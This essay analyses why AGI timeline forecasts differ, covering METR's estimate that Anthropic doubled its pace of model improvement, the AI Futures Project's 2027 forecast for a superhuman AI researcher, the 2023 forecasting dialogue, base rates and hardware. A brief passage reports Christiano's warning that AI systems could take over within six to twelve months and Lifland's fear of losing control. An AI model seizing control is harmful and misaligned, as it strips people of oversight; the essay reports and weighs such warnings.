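The equal weight on staff and compute is a guess. If staff count for 30% instead of half, making them 12 times as productive raises the overall pace only 1.5-fold. A better researcher chooses better experiments and learns more from the same chips, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every advance needs a fixed amount of computing and that more productive staff would therefore make no difference.

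Staff productivity is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old.

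The eightfold rise in code output is some evidence against a strict bottleneck, under which someone who spends half the week coding could at most double their output. Either staff have found good uses for more code per project, or much of the extra code is worth little. Someone replying to Kwa described the less impressive possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

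Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. By its definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy with no AI help but four hours of work from each technical employee every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with Mythos, and said its timelines would shorten radically if it believed Anthropic had.

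### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and, according to METR's account in thezvi, examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

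METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a measurement based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a broader judgement that also draws on interviews and non-public internal data.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
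| The same, with other reasonable ways of analysing the data | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, counting models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the present acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% | very uncertain |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making nearly two years of ordinary progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, which makes the result more striking because the whole speed-up must then have come from research. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising because progress depends so much on compute and gains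 get harder to find.

METR's 80% figure is a guess about October 2026. METR thought other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Some described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under the square-root formula, a 12-fold gain would roughly double the pace of progress, which is consistent with METR's estimate but only weakly supports it,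 since the formula's weights are guesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain differs from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

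METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas or chips for experiments. It found no convincing evidence of such a limit. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as more information came in, and it said it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

### How far to trust the estimate

The benchmark result is less certain than its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

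The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, so 1.4 could be the misleading number. A company can also temporarily improve faster than the field by catching up with its rivals. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score from any company has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, so there is little wider evidence of a recent speed-up.

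Much of the case rests on models that the public hasn't seen. METR's data include three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that outsiders underestimate progress because companies keep stronger models for their own use and run them with far more compute than customers do. He is right that internal models are the relevant ones for research inside the company, but three models are little evidence for a new trend.

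The tests also favour work that a program or another model can mark, so the index may exaggerate progress on messier tasks. Chan and Huamani report this caveat from METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, along with the possibility that the company's earlier progress was understated. METR also listed reasons for an error in the other direction, namely that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and that the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

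Outsiders can't settle any of this, because Anthropic's cuts to a report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible limits. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster.

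thezvi infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about how to put it together. It would be a mistake to assume that all of it points towards faster progress.

METR's independence is good but not perfect. It relies on companies for access and acknowledged that it might lose some of it in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, when evidence of rapid progress might please investors. None of this suggests that METR changed its findings, but it makes the redactions more of a problem.

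### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

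The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, but it matters because Anthropic was assessing its models against thresholds in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, now at METR, went further after reading the November report and judged that Anthropic seemed to have passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

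Anthropic's later estimates of the speed-up were higher, at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times afterwards for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's statements and METR's assessment are therefore closer than one would think from the headlines about a doubling. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis in the following weeks.

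### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to estimate that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures lead to roughly that number in two natural ways. If AI caused 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74. If it caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark result, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

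Applying the logarithmic calculation to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would be close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026. If AI caused only half of a doubling, the factor would be 1.4.

The group stresses that speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. By the square-root formula, staff would need to be nearly seven times as productive. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches this level in about April 2027, so real events were now five months ahead of it on this measure. In August the group had estimated that events were running behind the scenario.

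The group then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
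| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The group treats research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, as the main reason companies still need human researchers. They extend the recent trend in a straight line and get July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The forecast is early because the method assumes the recent pace will continue, though not that progress will speed up further.

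The productivity method extrapolates staff's reports of their own productivity along an exponential curve. The group thinks actual growth may be faster than exponential, but also that employees may overrate their productivity. The automation method uses a graph in which Anthropic sorted its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same data and expected Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. AI's share of the research is hard to extrapolate because it can't exceed 100% and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

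For the method based on the capabilities index, the group reasons that each extra point must recently have begun to speed up research more than earlier points did. If that effect keeps growing linearly and staff have reported their productivity accurately, SAR arrives in December 2027. It arrives in July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

If a software-only singularity happens, Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year. This forecast shows how quickly AI would advance if feedback overcame the growing difficulty of research, but it is not evidence that feedback will do so.

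The last method starts from the group's existing computer model, which produces thousands of possible futures. The group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in these futures was February 2027, partly because AI already had about as much research taste as a typical researcher by September. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the date later, since that implies slower growth than most of these futures had.

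A weakness of this filtering is that it takes the measurement as correct while keeping the structure of the model that failed to predict it. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 or more. When a measurement contradicts a model so strongly, either could be wrong. If METR's result is five times as likely when the true factor is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, someone who started at 4% should raise the probability to about 17%. Even if the result is 20 times as likely, the probability rises only to about 45%. The group looked for the cause of its mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

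The agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because they use much the same information from one company and the same people chose how to extend it. The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which the group sees as a reason to think those methods' dates are too late.

Every member of the group came to expect SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Lifland, quoted in thezvi, had previously given a median of around 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less, because in August he had already given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

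### Whether 2027 follows from a doubled pace

A forecaster can accept METR's estimate and still expect SAR much later. The table shows the wait from November 2026 if SAR needs 2, 6 or 15 more years of progress at the old pace. In one case, the pace stays at twice the old rate, and in the other, it keeps doubling every year, as it did in the year before METR's assessment.

| Progress still needed at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace doubles every year |
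|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 9 months |
| 6 years | 36 months | 19 months |
| 15 years | 90 months | 32 months |

If SAR was only two years away at the old pace, it arrives in 2027 even without further acceleration. If it was 15 years away, it arrives in 2034 at a steady doubled pace, and no earlier than mid-2029 even if the pace keeps doubling. The case for 2027 therefore depends on AI already being close to matching human researchers. METR's benchmark measurement can't establish that, because it compares two rates of improvement and doesn't measure how much progress is still needed.

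The evidence on how close AI is to SAR is mixed. An AI with the research taste of a typical researcher would be close, but the group's figure for taste comes from its model, not from a test. METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions by itself suggests that something important is still missing. But staff say their reliance on AI has grown quickly, so AI may soon gain what it lacks.

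The newsletter thezvi gives a somewhat later forecast than the AI Futures Project. Its writer puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates.

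Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, spoke about where AI was heading on three successive days in November and then recorded an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary, Christiano said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until researchers had made much more progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and security.

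Takeover is a different event from SAR or AGI, and "potential" doesn't specify a probability, so a reader can't score the statement without knowing whether Christiano meant a 5% chance or an even one. He clearly thinks, though, that AI may become capable of taking control by late 2027, which would require systems well beyond today's. Lifland voiced a similar fear that people might lose control of the future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

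### What a slowdown would do to these dates

The AI Futures Project's members published dates that assume AI development won't slow down, partly to argue that it should. They want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. If they succeed, nobody can score the forecast, because its assumption of no slowdown will be false.

A slowdown seemed more plausible in late 2026 than it had a year earlier. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. But METR, which was working at Anthropic when Amodei made the call, estimated that in October the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before.

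A slowdown delays SAR more if SAR is further away. Halving the pace from now on postpones it by one year if it is a year away, and by ten years if it is ten years away. If only one company slows down, the delay may be even shorter, since SAR arrives when any company builds it. If the leader stopped completely and the next company was six months behind, SAR would arrive about six months later.

The effect also depends on what companies restrict. In the fastest case in this section's first table, AI's help cuts the second doubling from 18 months to 9 and the third from 27 months to 7. If feedback is that strong, a limit on using AI for AI research would slow progress far more than a short pause in training. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because most of AI's contribution so far comes from assisting people, and an outsider can't easily tell an engineer who uses AI to fix a website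 from one who uses it to improve the next model.

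## Why the dates differ

The table sets out the main forecasts and their assumptions. "None stated" means that the forecaster attached no explicit condition.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Method | Hardware | Is deep learning enough? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | Trend in computing per dollar | Sets the date | Predates the question | None stated |
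| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2040 | Compute needed against compute affordable | Sets the date | Yes, with enough compute | None stated |
| Carmack, 2023 | Signs of life of AGI | 60% by 2030 | Judgement | A threshold, probably passed | Yes, with about six new ideas | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Researchers' judgement | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Science continues undisturbed |
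| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 | Judgement | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Excels in every non-physical profession | 50% by 2050 | Panel's judgement | Left to panellists | Left to panellists | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI", including a robotics task | October 2032 | Crowd's judgement | Left to forecasters | Left to forecasters | None stated |
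| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Judgement | Not stated | Continual learning and memory still unsolved | None stated |
| Benjamin Todd, October 2026 | Transformative AI | 70% before 2036 | Trends in compute, spending and staff | Slows progress from about 2030 | Probably | None stated |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | Growth in computing and data | A main driver | Some gaps remain | None stated |
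| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Measured speed-up of AI research | Keeps growing as before | Yes | No deliberate slowdown |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they predict different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, and machines that do every task more cheaply than people could arrive in 2042.

Comparing one forecaster's dates for several milestones shows how much the definition matters. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap between an AI that takes over AI research and one that beats top experts at everything. Definitions therefore probably account for a few years of the difference among forecasts of what AI can do at a computer. They could account for decades when a milestone includes physical work or every occupation, although the 56-year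 gap in the latest AI Impacts survey is partly due to wording.

### Three forecasts of the same event

Asking several people about the same milestone removes differences of definition. In November 2023 Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. He asked when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question, but Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

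Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence and when somebody would have that much. Kokotajlo's compute estimate was hundreds or thousands of times lower. He no longer trusted comparisons with the brain, and he thought a model could learn mostly from quick predictions, followed by a little training on long tasks. He guessed that 100 trillion quick predictions and 100 million tasks of about 12 days each would probably be enough.

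A moderate disagreement about compute produced medians nine years apart because developers could scale up quickly for only a few more years, by spending more on chips that were already available. After that they would have to wait for new factories, so anyone who expected AI to miss the milestone during the period of fast growth had to expect it much later. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone during that period, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

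Erdil gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that compute models had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of the models, so his doubt explains nearly all of the 27 years between their forecasts. For example, if he put the chance of automation within 40 years at 80% assuming the models were right and 20% assuming they were wrong, his overall chance would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. He also gave a one-in-five chance that automation would take more than 175 years.

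Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more about what AI lacked than about whether those weaknesses mattered. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can run companies, whereas language models were poor at learning things unlike their training data. She expected the first AI engineers to have instincts for coding the way a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. She thought these systems could still speed up AI research, but that their weaknesses would cause many small problems that took time to fix. Erdil thought the weaknesses might keep AI from replacing people for decades, and mentioned reports that GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to make mistakes but thought it would be enough if they noticed and recovered from them.

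They also disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's research on algorithms would go about ten times faster with AI engineers who worked at ten times human speed. Cotra thought a system that looked like a good engineer would provide much less than a tenfold speedup until companies had reorganized their work around it. Erdil expected AI to help engineers without replacing them, because it might lose track of a long problem or choose poor research directions.

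### What would have changed their minds

Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in the third quarter of 2026. He meant it as a thought experiment, and it ran about a year faster than his median forecast. Each forecaster estimated the chance of "AGI by 2027" if events had followed the scenario up to a given stage.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
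| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: it plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: it works like a colleague, keeps learning, and doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
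| Early 2026: it does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

By late 2025 in the scenario, Kokotajlo's odds have risen 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. The same events would therefore have changed their odds by similar factors, and they would still have disagreed because they started so far apart. Only the last stage brings them together, by raising Erdil's odds another 44-fold. Erdil assumed that an AI doing "all the work" could run the whole company. If it could do only the research, he said, his odds would change much less, or perhaps not at all.

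Real events seem to be about a year behind this scenario. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin dates the arrival of agents that could handle whole projects to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's researchers may have doubled their productivity since then, but no released model keeps learning from its work. The last stage had not arrived by autumn 2026, when staff told METR that AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

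Wiblin also notes that agents became useful because their error rate fell far enough, without any progress he could see on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. This supports Kokotajlo and Cotra's view that AI can do a lot of valuable work despite those weaknesses, though so far that work has mostly been programming.

In Erdil's median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and single AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year after ten. Both estimates were several times too slow. AI won gold in less than two years, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026. Erdil also expected AI to be valuable without transforming the economy, and that has held up so far.

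Cotra had expected too little progress from AI in one respect and too much in another. In early 2025 she wrote, in a comment under the dialogue, that AI was improving on tasks of up to a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected an assistant that could book her flights and do simple shopping, and instead she was still getting almost no use out of AI. She said that if she had seen both the fast test results and such an assistant, her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's.

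One proposed test addressed the central disagreement with Erdil. Developers would train a system on some kinds of video game, such as platformers and adventures, and then give it a first-person shooter. If it played decently after about an hour, Erdil would move substantially towards Cotra's date. The closest result so far is GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but this is only partial evidence because outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra was trained on.

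Erdil has moved furthest since 2023. He cut his median from 40 years to 30 in early 2025, then to about 20 years, or around 2045, that April in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). He made that last estimate before AI solved open problems in mathematics and METR published its study of Anthropic. Kokotajlo moved his date later during 2025, then earlier again. In November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, close to his 2023 answer.

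Cotra now expects much faster progress than she did. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing a simple extrapolation, not giving her median, and she called for much more and much better evidence. On these figures the gap between the earliest and latest of the three has roughly halved, to about 17 years, and most of that is due to Erdil.

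### Recent trends and long-run base rates

The largest cause of disagreement is how far forecasters trust recent trends, and Erdil's doubt about compute models is one example. The alternative to extending a trend is to start from a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened in the past.

A very simple base rate comes from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen for *n* years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is

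*m* ÷ (*m* + *n* + 1)

AI research got its name in 1956, so by the end of 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives within the next 71 years, by the end of 2097. It ignores everything people have learned about AI, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

If a trend points to AGI between 2027 and 2034, with each year equally likely, a forecaster who partly trusts it can average these probabilities with the ones they would otherwise use.

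| Weight on the trend | Median date |
|---|---|
| 100% | end of 2030 |
| 80% | late 2031 |
| 60% | early 2033 |
| 40% | early 2041 |
| 20% | 2069 |
| 0% | end of 2097 |

Lowering the weight on the trend from 100% to 60% delays the median by just over two years. Lowering it from 60% to 40% adds eight years, and from 40% to 20% another 28. Once the weight is below half, the trend alone can't bring the total probability to 50%, so the rest has to come from the slow base rate. Two forecasters with fairly similar opinions of the evidence can therefore publish medians decades apart. Their probabilities of AGI by 2034 would differ much less. In this example, they are about 64% with a 60% weight on the trend and 46% with a 40% weight.

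This cause can account for 20 to 30 years of the difference between forecasts, as it did between Cotra and Erdil. It probably also explains much of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts, though those two groups forecast different milestones.

Forecasters who trust trends can still disagree about how long one will last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, which would suggest a median of about three years to AGI. The same post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Lifland and colleagues think growth could instead speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and they acknowledge that disagreement about this leads to vastly different predictions. At the doubling times METR has measured, the choice of trend changes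 the date when AI can complete year-long tasks by about three years.

Forecasters also differ in how they allow for delays. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that he would add about three years to a forecast to cover unexpected problems, and someone replied that forecasters should normally multiply the whole wait instead. For an event four years away, adding three years and doubling give nearly the same answer, but for one 15 years away they differ by 12 years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, and that this is no reason to flatten a measured trend. He is right about trends such as the price of chips, but his argument is harder to apply to AGI because a forecaster still has to imagine the steps from a high test score to a system that can do the job.

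### From test scores to useful work

An AI system may be able to do a job years before employers use it. This lag delays only milestones that depend on use, such as a change in employment. In the comments on the dialogue, one person thought the lag would add at most one or two decades, and a reply put it at one to five years. Erdil had said that even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy.

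Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) compares this lag with the speed of further progress. Its writer, Scott Alexander, gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects the first kind of AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. So in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI arrives while many offices are still adapting to its predecessor. A forecaster who defines AGI by its economic effects could therefore give a date several years later than one who defines it by ability, even if both expect research to progress at the same speed.

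Test scores may also overstate what AI can do, which would delay every milestone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would have predicted. The data span only a few months and include little from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, but they cover real tasks, which most time-horizon forecasts lack.

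How much the gap between test tasks and real tasks delays a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If AI can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as the test tasks, but both lengths double every four months, performance on real tasks stays 13 months behind. If the length of real tasks it can handle doubles only every eight months, going from three hours to a working year takes just over six years instead of three. Naam's evidence suggests the gap is growing.

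The distinction also explains two predictions that might otherwise seem contradictory. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have an even chance of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, if the results are easy to check. Yet it puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. A forecaster who thought the results of all research were as easy to check would give a much higher figure.

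The gap between test scores and use could account for one to five years among people who expect AI to help with its own adoption, and ten to twenty years among people who don't.

### Access to unreleased results

Company researchers can see models that outsiders can't, but this seems to explain only a few years of the disagreement. Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. This shift is a rough measure of how much information about three unreleased models and some internal data can change an outsider's forecast. thezvi read the same report and still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

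Data from one company can also mislead. Later in November OpenAI published its own data, which Mother Jones considers richer than METR's public report. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models were improving only slightly faster than before, even though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If the two companies are at a similar stage, METR's result may reflect Anthropic's recent history more than AI research in general. If Anthropic is ahead, OpenAI might see the same speed-up later.

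The 2023 dialogue gives another reason not to attribute too much of the difference to inside access. Kokotajlo was the only one of the three participants at an AI company, and he declined to describe some of the improvements he had in mind. But his median was still 2027 in early 2025, after he had left OpenAI in 2024. Company heads do have some advantage in forecasting over short periods. Todd calculates that one would have done well to assume that their predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true. That is an error of up to a year, much smaller than the disagreements about base rates.

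### Who chooses to forecast

Few people publish detailed AGI forecasts, and many of them know one another. Mother Jones reports that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and that METR has acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. In early 2025 Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily on dates to engineers at METR and Redwood Research because they had much more experience using AI. Her forecast and theirs are therefore no longer independent evidence.

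Forecasters tend to move their dates together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected forecasts from 15 people and organisations who define AGI in roughly the same way, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 only Todd moved earlier, while several others moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. They may all have been responding correctly to the same news, but 15 forecasts based on the same few models provide much less information than 15 independent ones.

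The choice of forecasters could shift a group's median by anything from almost nothing to about a decade. LEAP's four professions gave much the same forecasts, which suggests that profession matters little, but in one AI Impacts survey forecasts differed by 11 years depending on where people had studied. This effect overlaps with the other causes, because people who trust recent trends are more likely to take up AI forecasting.

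Selection doesn't always favour people who think AI is dangerous or about to advance very rapidly. Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and he still doubts that AI research will speed itself up dramatically.

### Where hardware matters

Hardware plays a different part in each kind of forecast, so the same news about chips should move some dates and leave others alone.

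In compute-based forecasts such as Kurzweil's and Cotra's, hardware determines the date. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, reaching that level would take 5.6 years at the recent growth rate of 12-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still became three times as efficient every year, it would take 12.6 years. The halt in compute growth would therefore delay AGI by seven years, or more if researchers also found fewer algorithmic improvements because they lacked chips.

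Carmack's forecast requires a minimum level of hardware, which AI companies have probably already reached. The date of his milestone depends on when somebody finds the missing ideas. A halt in hardware progress would keep such a system expensive to run but would hardly change that date, and faster chips are only weak evidence that he will be right.

The argument for 2027 assumes that hardware keeps growing at roughly the same rate while research speeds up. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found Anthropic's score on its capabilities index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, roughly double the old pace. If compute still contributes about 0.56 times the old pace, as it did before, algorithms must contribute the other 1.44. Progress would then continue at first at 1.44 times the old pace even if training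 compute stopped growing.

That conclusion relies on METR's judgement, which outsiders can't check, that training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Mother Jones notes that the gains of recent years came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. If compute did cause part of the speed-up, the forecast for 2027 depends more on chips than its authors assume.

Chips are already scarce. Wiblin reports that the price of a given amount of computing has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. If the shortage lasts, each dollar will buy less training than compute-based forecasts assume, so their dates should move later, while Carmack's date should not change.
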